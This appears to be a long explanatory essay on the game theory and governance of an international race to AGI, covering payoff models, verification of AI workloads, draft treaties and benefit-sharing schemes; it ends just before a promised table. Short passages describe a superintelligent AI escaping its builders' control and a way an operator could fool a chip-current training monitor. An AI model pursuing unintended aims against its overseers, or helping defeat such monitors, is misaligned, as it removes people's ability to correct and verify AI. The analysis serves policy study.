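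A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and pays *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* 0.25 and *c* 10. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 80 = 20, which is more than the cost. The table shows the expected payoffs, with country 1's on the left.

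| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. If *c* were 30, accelerating alone would bring only 50, and the game would be a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. A country that expected its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because it would bear *c* either way.

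People who favour racing in effect claim that *A* − *B* grows faster than *c* as AI approaches AGI. Anyone who thinks the danger grows faster can use the same inequality to argue for restraint.

Tan replies that once a race is under way, even a huge danger won't stop it. Suppose AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. It costs *I* to deploy, it is safe with probability π, and if it isn't safe, both sides lose *D*. The payoffs are:

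- Deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. If *V* is 100, π is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200, deploying first has a payoff of −60 and letting the rival deploy first has a payoff of −100. Tan calls this the "suicide region", in which a country deploys a system even though it expects a net loss.

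The algebra is right, but the second line assumes that the rival will deploy its system at the same point and with the same chance of disaster. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than −60. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues are describing the decision before a race begins, and treats the rival's acceleration as given. The result explains why a race is so hard to stop from within, but it gives a country no reason to start one, or to continue once it has good evidence that its rival has stopped.

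### Why repetition may not rescue cooperation

How well the fear of losing future cooperation deters cheating depends on the payoffs and on how much each side values the future. Let *R* be what each side gets per round while both cooperate, *T* what a side gets in the round it cheats, and *P* what each side gets per round after cooperation has collapsed. Let δ, the weight on the future, be how much a payoff next round counts compared with the same payoff now.

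Cooperating for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *T* = 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the temptation, *T*, rises to 20, the threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.89.

Stronger AI can also lower δ, because the weight on the future includes the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, and there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody wins the race for good. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is enough for cooperation when *T* is 5 but not when *T* is 20. When *T* is 20, even perfectly patient governments couldn't keep cooperating if the yearly chance of the race ending were above about 11 per cent.

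The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts AI with fishing. Countries that overfish eventually ruin their own catch, but they get many chances to change course, and everybody can see the damage. An AI lead may instead grow with use, and outsiders can't easily see how big it is.

Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated game that ends when AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability *p* that it doesn't arrive, and both countries then collect returns from ordinary AI. These are *C* each if both keep to the baseline, *D* each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

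[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

The left-hand side is the net gain from accelerating, multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives in this round. The right-hand side is how much more a country earns in the meantime by being careful than by accelerating alone. In the example above, the net gain is 20 − 10 = 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn at least 1.1 more per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 10 more.

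Cooperation is easier if the countries can react to each other. In what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If *C* is 3, *D* is 1, *F* is 5 and the other figures are unchanged, the formula of Abraham and colleagues implies that cooperation holds as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below one half. If *A* − *B* then grows from 80 to 400, the chance has to be below one in six.

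Both versions assume that the two governments agree on how large the prize and the danger are. The repeated version also keeps *p* constant, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may become more likely with each round of research. If so, an agreement could be stable for years and then fail without either government changing its aims.

### When a government could buy AGI

In 2020, Levin and Maas predicted a sudden change of this kind. They argued that research towards AGI might reach a "runway", a stage at which scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and mostly engineering remains. Before then, extra money does little to speed up progress because nobody knows what to spend it on. The American government could have spent a large part of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into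 parts that separate teams could work on at once, so more money could speed up the work.

Governments give up little by cooperating while none of them could build AGI quickly, however much it spent, because cheating would bring only modest gains, such as better tools for cyberattacks. They may therefore sign agreements and appear committed to them. But each keeps reassessing whether it could build AGI quickly. Once a government concludes that it could, it also realises that its rivals can, and may start at once for fear that they will.

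Levin and Maas estimated the cost of a full sprint from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak. That share was about $80 billion a year in 2020, while the ITER fusion reactor was costing just under $2 billion a year. They thought a full sprint would be beyond the private sector and that the field probably hadn't reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year to spend.

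Companies' spending has since made the first of these judgements look doubtful. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 projection by Goldman Sachs that private investment in AI would approach $200 billion a year. This total covers many firms, so it isn't directly comparable with one national project, but companies can pay for much of a sprint themselves. Levin and Maas also suggested treating a sudden surge of investment in AI laboratories as a sign that the runway was near, and by that test investors, at least, seem to think it is.

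The evidence about governments is more mixed. The American commission's call for a new Manhattan Project fits the prediction well. But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, so it is not yet clear that states are racing each other.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

Most people who support racing accept that it adds some danger but think that losing would be worse. A less common argument is that speed itself could make war less likely. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND produced with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

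Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments can't tell what their rivals' systems can do and so assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period. AGI could also help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid wars neither side wanted.

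Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of how much compute each is using. She admits that this transparency creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive may fall behind. A race also makes secrecy more attractive, so racing could destroy the transparency that was supposed to make it safe.

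She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That looks less likely given how quickly the time horizons METR measures have grown. If AGI is only a few years off, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is less to gain by hurrying.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks competition is already making developers careless. He notes that companies used to hold back a finished model for many months, whereas outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks. As armed forces adopt AI, he fears a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides escalate a conflict before humans can intervene. More speed would increase that danger even if each side knew exactly what the other had.

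Kreps seems to disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's capability because they are concerned with different dangers. This knowledge can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but it can also tempt a team just behind the leader to skip its safety tests.

### Whether a lead would bring domination

The case for racing weakens if the winner can't dominate the loser. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy practically all its weapons at the first attempt, using a plan that nobody could test in realistic conditions. The defender could set up decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's cities beforehand. Even for a country with far better drones,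 it would be very dangerous to invade a rival that could still destroy a few of its cities.

This is a strong argument about conquest, and it applies directly to the United States and China. It applies less to wealth, because a country with AGI might come to lead every important industry, and nuclear weapons wouldn't protect its rivals' exports. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely on an ally's.

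A lead may also be hard to keep. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly, and Brundage reports that the leading companies are years away from being able to stop the most sophisticated state hackers. In the RAND model, theft raises *B*, the value of coming second. If *B* rises from 20 to 70 in the earlier example, the gain from accelerating alone drops to 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, which is less than the cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But a thief still needs enough compute to run a stolen model, so a country with far more chips could keep some of its lead.

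Governments' beliefs about AGI may matter more than whether those beliefs are true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders will act on what they expect AGI to do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it has the same reason to race, or even to attack, as one that is right. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing both came to accept Fearon's argument, each would put a lower value on *A* − *B* and have less reason to accelerate.

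## The view that shared danger makes cooperation self-interested

A government might also hold back because it fears its own AI. An AI strong enough to defeat every rival could also defeat the government that built it. People who take this view accept most of what supporters of racing say about the value of winning, but they think the danger to the winner grows with that value. If so, two governments that care only about themselves could both prefer to stop racing.

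In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of those who support a race to superintelligence. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For that, the AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, and it would have to overcome a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. But methods for controlling a weaker system might fail on a much stronger one, and a sudden leap would leave developers little time to find new ones. If the AI then pursued aims that nobody intended, the state that built it would be as unable to defend itself as any other.

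A supporter of racing could reply that many small gains might add up to a permanent lead without any sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see such a lead coming and would have time to steal the technology or attack the project. That is plausible for China, though most countries could do neither.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with supporters of racing that better models also help safety research, because researchers can study them and use them as assistants. But much safety research consists of tests that show when a model has become too dangerous to develop further, and these are of little use to a developer under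 too much competitive pressure to stop.

### Who would bear each danger

Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI that pursues aims they didn't intend. If the AI were strong enough, the winner of the race, the loser and countries that never joined would all suffer. Each state therefore has a strong reason to want everybody to stop. Its reason to stop alone is weaker, because the danger remains if its rival carries on. This is why the disaster term dropped out of Tan's comparison between deploying first and letting the rival do so.

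Misuse can happen even when the AI does what its users want. A terrorist group could use it to design a biological weapon, which would threaten every country. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could use it to seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would make a coup far more likely to succeed, so even if the United States won the race, it could lose the democracy it was racing to protect. The winner's citizens would bear the danger of a coup, but the leaders who decide whether to race might gain from one. Katzke and Futerman leave out this conflict of interest because they treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive.

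A rival might also start a war to stop the leader from winning. If China believed that an American project would soon be able to disarm it, China might attack the project's data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or missiles. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. China might not know how close the project was, but such a project would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. The United States would also lose its lead if China could steal the technology, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

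Both sides would suffer in such a war, but the leader can make it less likely by slowing down, even without an agreement. The danger depends on what the rival believes. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change its payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table gives one state's payoffs at each step, and the other state's payoffs mirror them.

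| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the dangers only from the payoff when both states race, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when they lower the payoff for racing while the other state holds back, and it becomes a stag hunt when they raise the payoff for both holding back. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and once this risk is counted, the danger alone can end the prisoner's dilemma.

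Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth −5, joint restraint is worth 3 and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both sides. A state that races against a restrained rival wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *r*. Its expected payoff is

10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 10 − 110*r*

This is less than 3 once *r* passes 7/110, or about 6.4 per cent. A state that expected its rival to hold back would then do better by holding back too.

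Now suppose that a lone racer runs a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a race between the two runs a 15 per cent risk, with equal chances of winning. The expected payoffs are:

- Race alone: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- Hold back while the rival races: 0.9 × (−5) − 0.1 × 100 = −14.5
- Both race: 0.85 × 2.5 − 0.15 × 100 = −12.9

The 2.5 is the average of winning and losing.

| | B holds back | B races |
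|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −14.5, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −14.5 | −12.9, −12.9 |

If B holds back, A should too, because a payoff of 3 is better than −1. If B races, A should race, because −12.9 is better than −14.5. This is a stag hunt, and A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 29 per cent chance that B will. If a two-way race carried a 17 per cent risk instead, A should hold back even if it were certain B would race.

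The result depends heavily on risks that nobody can measure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* also uses 15 per cent for the risk of a race, citing surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster. But it puts the typical median forecast for human extinction at about 5 per cent. If a state racing alone ran only that risk, racing would be worth 4.5, more than joint restraint, so the state would want to race even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

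The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. American leaders would build it if they thought Chinese domination was as bad as extinction. In the example above, if the value of losing is −100 instead of −5, the game is still a stag hunt, but A needs to be 92 per cent sure that B will hold back before it holds back too.

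This weakens Katzke and Futerman's claim that the worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. Here the gap between the two outcomes grows from about 16 to about 56, yet the state needs to be much more certain, because it now loses so much if it trusts a rival that races.

### Why both sides must believe in the danger

Shared danger makes restraint self-interested only for those who believe the danger is serious. Suppose that A puts the risks at 10 and 15 per cent, as before, but B puts them at 3 and 4.5 per cent. B then values racing alone at 6.7, more than joint restraint, and it also prefers to race if A races. A can work this out, so it races too, even if its own estimate is correct.

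Two sides that fear the same danger may still fail to cooperate if neither knows that the other fears it. If A thinks B is probably unworried, A may become less than 29 per cent confident that B will hold back, and B may make the same mistake about A. The RAND model of the race also depended on the two governments agreeing about the danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that belief in the danger is spreading. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a later poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are only indirect signs of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, and the paper finds that the conditions for a moratorium currently seem limited.

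Its model also includes a case called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A pause makes sense in more cases if neither state is sure that anyone can build superintelligence, because a desperate sprint then looks less worthwhile.

A state's conduct affects what its rival believes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the superpowers were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. A state that started to race could therefore cause the race it feared. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race anyway.

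Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Both parts of this advice fit the stag hunt.

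### What inspectors could check

The main objection to such an agreement is that a state could sign it and then race in secret. In the first version of the example, cheating would be a mistake even if nobody found out, because a state that races alone gets −1 instead of 3. Inspections would mainly reassure each side that the other understood this.

Inspectors have more to do if a signatory privately thinks the danger is small. On B's estimates, undetected cheating is worth 6.7 to B, but the payoff falls to −2.1 if A discovers it and races as well. Cheating beats honest restraint only if the chance of discovery is below about 42 per cent. Inspectors could therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating, provided they found the others early, because a signatory that had already gained a large lead by cheating might be willing to race openly.

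Large data centres are the easiest to find, because satellites can photograph their construction and a frontier project needs thousands of specialised chips. New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, notes that American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, though they would still have to find those already in use.

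It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A treaty might let companies keep running existing models (inference) but forbid them to train new ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the electricity flowing into an AI chip could reveal the difference. He recorded 23.4 hours of current and gave a detection program examples only of permitted work (inference and idling). The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

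The result is promising but comes from a small experiment. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips and a monitor on each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that an operator could undermine the monitor by secretly training a model while inspectors were recording the "permitted" examples. The monitor could then miss later training without any warning.

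Engineers are also working on other verification methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 specialists, mentions recomputation, in which inspectors repeat part of a calculation to see whether they get the declared result. It also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove a statement about its work without revealing the work. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying only on checks that chips are running permitted models. Checking that training stays within an agreed limit is technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

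The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready for a treaty. The blogger David (in Somerville) surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) and concluded that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so states would give up much less by signing a treaty.

Better algorithms are among the hardest things to control, because a researcher can invent one without a large data centre. Each improvement reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and small training runs are easier to hide than large ones. Developers may also learn to spread a large run over many small sites. Katzke and Futerman admit that this, or much more efficient algorithms, would make an agreement harder to verify.

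Internal use is hard to check because it can look like ordinary business. A company might run a model for customers in the morning and use the same chips for AI research in the afternoon. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies would have to account for all their compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose logging every job and having auditors check how much compute goes into making AI more capable. They judge the basic version too easy to cheat but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

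Inspections can also reveal secrets that states need to protect. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who found that states rarely agree to limit arms because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten security. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't closely integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both. That is doubtful while companies build their best commercial models with much the same methods, and in the same kind of data centre, as they would use to build a superintelligence.

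### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI has made the most detailed attempt to write these ideas into law. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop work towards superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using current models, and developers could still work on safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

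The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Trager and colleagues would require developers to have a licence starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly four years to reach the ban threshold. They could pass the lower threshold in about two weeks, so small secret runs would remain possible.

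The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make small training runs more powerful. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would look for forbidden work by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. The restrictions on science would be severe, since members would also have to stop people from teaching or publishing the forbidden methods. The monitoring could become less effective if AI systems took over much of the research, because there would be fewer people to interview.

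States that stay outside the agreement could also undermine it. MIRI concedes that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's restraint, and that researchers might move to wherever the work was still legal. It proposes keeping advanced chips from non-members, offering members supervised access to computing, and escalating from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states respond to forbidden weapons programmes. But North Korea got its bomb despite the sanctions. Unlike the nuclear treaty, a superintelligence treaty might not survive even one such failure.

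The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected to an earlier call for a ban on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reports its warning that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, so their treaty needs both countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a broader objection. In a November 2026 essay that Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and he believes developers can build it safely.

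Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty, and that progress in AI would make it less effective. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a milder treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits, and an international network of government safety institutes could pause work that it judged too risky. This would give up fewer of AI's benefits and might attract more members. But it relies on the institutes recognising a dangerous model in time, which they can't do reliably with today's tests.

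### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a different plan, which would slow AI development and make it more transparent. In the story it tells, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and over the next decade dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and advance together. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040*, they explained that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They call the story a recommendation rather than a prediction.

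*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan to make all AI research public, whereas MIRI's draft would suppress dangerous research. Under the plan, anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Governments would discuss work that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. Developers would keep secret only their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that someone would need to copy it.

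Openness on this scale could remove much of the reason to race, because a company that made a breakthrough could not keep it to itself. It would also let outsiders look for dangers that a developer had missed or ignored. But anyone who refused to join could also read the research, as could small groups looking for ways to misuse it. Openness could also lead a laggard to cut its precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, so it needs strict limits on what a laggard can do with what it learns.

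The AI Futures Project would back these limits with "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. This might deter a sudden attempt to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were already uneasy about a similar idea, "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. A state that wrongly believed its rival was cheating might fire missiles at a data centre and start a nuclear war. They couldn't say whether such threats would be more dangerous than a race.

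Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The case for a delay requires a substantial danger but not a certain one, as the example with a 10 per cent risk shows. The critics are also right that delay has a drawback, since sick people would wait longer for any cures that a superintelligence could find. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, replied that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoid its risks. In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown.

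Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Axios' *First look* (2026) points to a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an American administration that had only recently come round to AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good", even to people who probably wouldn't listen. Larsen (2026) acknowledged in *Plan A* "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and asked others to write equally detailed rival scenarios. Governments could also build confidence through smaller steps, such as a channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

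The United States would give up the most under the plan, because it would lose its lead and its companies would lose their trade secrets. If American leaders thought the danger was great enough, a lower risk of catastrophe would make up for these losses. If they thought the danger was only moderate, they would want something else in return, and so would any smaller country that had the chips or energy to start its own project.

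## The view that cooperation must be paid for with a share of AI's resources

A country gives up something valuable when it stops its own AI project or withholds its chips from someone else's. People who take this view think that whoever leads in AI will have to compensate other countries for such sacrifices. While AI is narrow, access to a large market may be enough. As AI nears AGI, they expect other countries to want a share of the compute, the models or the income.

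Foreign markets would matter less because countries export largely to pay for imports. If AGI let the leader design its own medicines, write all its own software and run its own factories, it would need fewer imports and so fewer foreign customers. A leader that earns 100 at home and 30 abroad would lose 23 per cent of its income if it lost its foreign customers. If AGI raised its home income to 1,000 while foreigners could still spend only 30, it would lose 3 per cent.

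Other countries would meanwhile need the leader more. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) expects the first countries with advanced AI to take an outsized share of the gains, which would make it harder for the rest to catch up. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) add that AI could do the work that poorer countries now compete for with low wages.

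Foreign markets probably wouldn't become worthless. Even a country that is better than its neighbours at making everything gains by buying some goods from them, because it can then use its own chips and power stations for something more valuable. For now, a big market can also help a country get resources. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could use its customers as leverage to demand frontier models and the means to build its own.

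### What a leader still needs from abroad

Chips are the hardest input to replace. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and O'Keefe notes that Japan, South Korea, Germany and the UK also hold key patents or produce key inputs. An AGI might design substitutes, but building the factories and getting them working could still take years. An embargo would leave the leader with the chips it already had, so suppliers could delay its next system much more easily than they could stop it from running its current one.

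Countries with spare energy and land have less leverage, because a developer can put a data centre in many places. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) describes the Gulf states as emerging partners in AI's physical infrastructure, but the United States can also build data centres at home. The research organisation Forethought points out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in its likely partner countries, and that governments could commission power plants or waive environmental rules.

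Dependence on minerals is more serious in the short run. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, so it could raise costs for chip makers elsewhere. Other countries have deposits, but new mines and refineries take years to open.

A leader may also need foreign money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and even the American government might struggle to put that much into one project.

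All these needs are greatest before the leader has AGI. Its partners can bargain for a share now, but most of the wealth would come later, when they have less that the leader needs.

### Compute, models or money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a leader in AI could share: the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. The value of each depends on who receives it. A middle power here means a country such as South Korea, which has wealth and engineers but no leading AI developer.

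| What the leader shares | A poorer state | A middle power | A rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, data and skills | Systems suited to local languages and needs, if it has the power supply and engineers | A chance to build its own advanced AI | A smaller gap to the leader |
| Access to models | Help with health, farming and schools | Higher productivity, but dependence on a foreign supplier | Some benefits of winning, which the leader can cut off |
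| Money | Freedom to spend on its most urgent needs | Compensation for lost industries | A softer defeat, or funds for more chips |

Compute alone does little for many poor countries. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Countries need less to use finished models than to use compute, but early in 2025 a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries.

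Markets may spread some of these benefits anyway. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. No country will give up much for a model it can download for free. But if a leader kept its AGI to itself, access to it would be worth a lot more.

When the leader in an AI race shares with a rival, what it shares can matter more than how much. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing enough income to halve enmity can double the leader's safety, while sharing enough technology to halve its lead can halve its safety. Doing both leaves safety unchanged. Dennis and colleagues also warn that shared technology could tempt a trailing rival into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

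### When sharing benefits becomes sharing power

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver much as it was, from power sharing, which changes it. The United States would be sharing benefits if it let a foreign health ministry use an older model under supervision, and sharing power if it handed over the weights of its best model or a veto over how anyone used it. Justen admits that the line is blurry, since a large enough irrevocable payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

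A country is more likely to demand power when it is asked to give up more. A small state with no frontier developer might adopt safety rules in return for cheap access to models, because it would give up little by following them. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI. If the United States later broke its word, China would have given up its own programme for little in return.

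### Chips for Peace and the windfall clause

O'Keefe proposes giving countries a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting safety rules, and using control over chips to enforce those rules. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the agreement, and most other states could join. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with the Global South, by subsidising models, providing computing capacity or giving cash. Together, members would also keep high-risk AI, and the chips needed to make it, from non-members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

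*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a similar plan, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states without certified AI regulation couldn't import advanced chips. These states would lose the means to build frontier AI, whereas under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme they would mainly lose customers.

O'Keefe thinks his plan works best if private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government building AGI for its own security would have to regulate itself. China is also trying to establish an independent chip industry, and if it succeeds, the threat of exclusion will be much weaker.

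Companies could make their own promise by signing a windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. Bova and colleagues added this pledge to the race model. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by O'Keefe and colleagues, would apply it only to profits that a firm couldn't earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the profit threshold could be as high as a tangible fraction of world output.

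Signing early has a low expected cost. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $2 trillion above the threshold, and promises to give away half of that amount. The expected cost is $1 billion, which it might recover in goodwill. If it does earn the $2 trillion, keeping the promise will cost $1 trillion.

OpenAI began with a similar rule, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues write that by January 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. OpenAI had not yet earned a windfall, so its promise came under pressure much earlier than the example suggests. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

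### An international AGI project

Forethought's proposal goes further by giving partner countries part ownership of the project that builds AGI. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that governments created to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The table shows who would get what.

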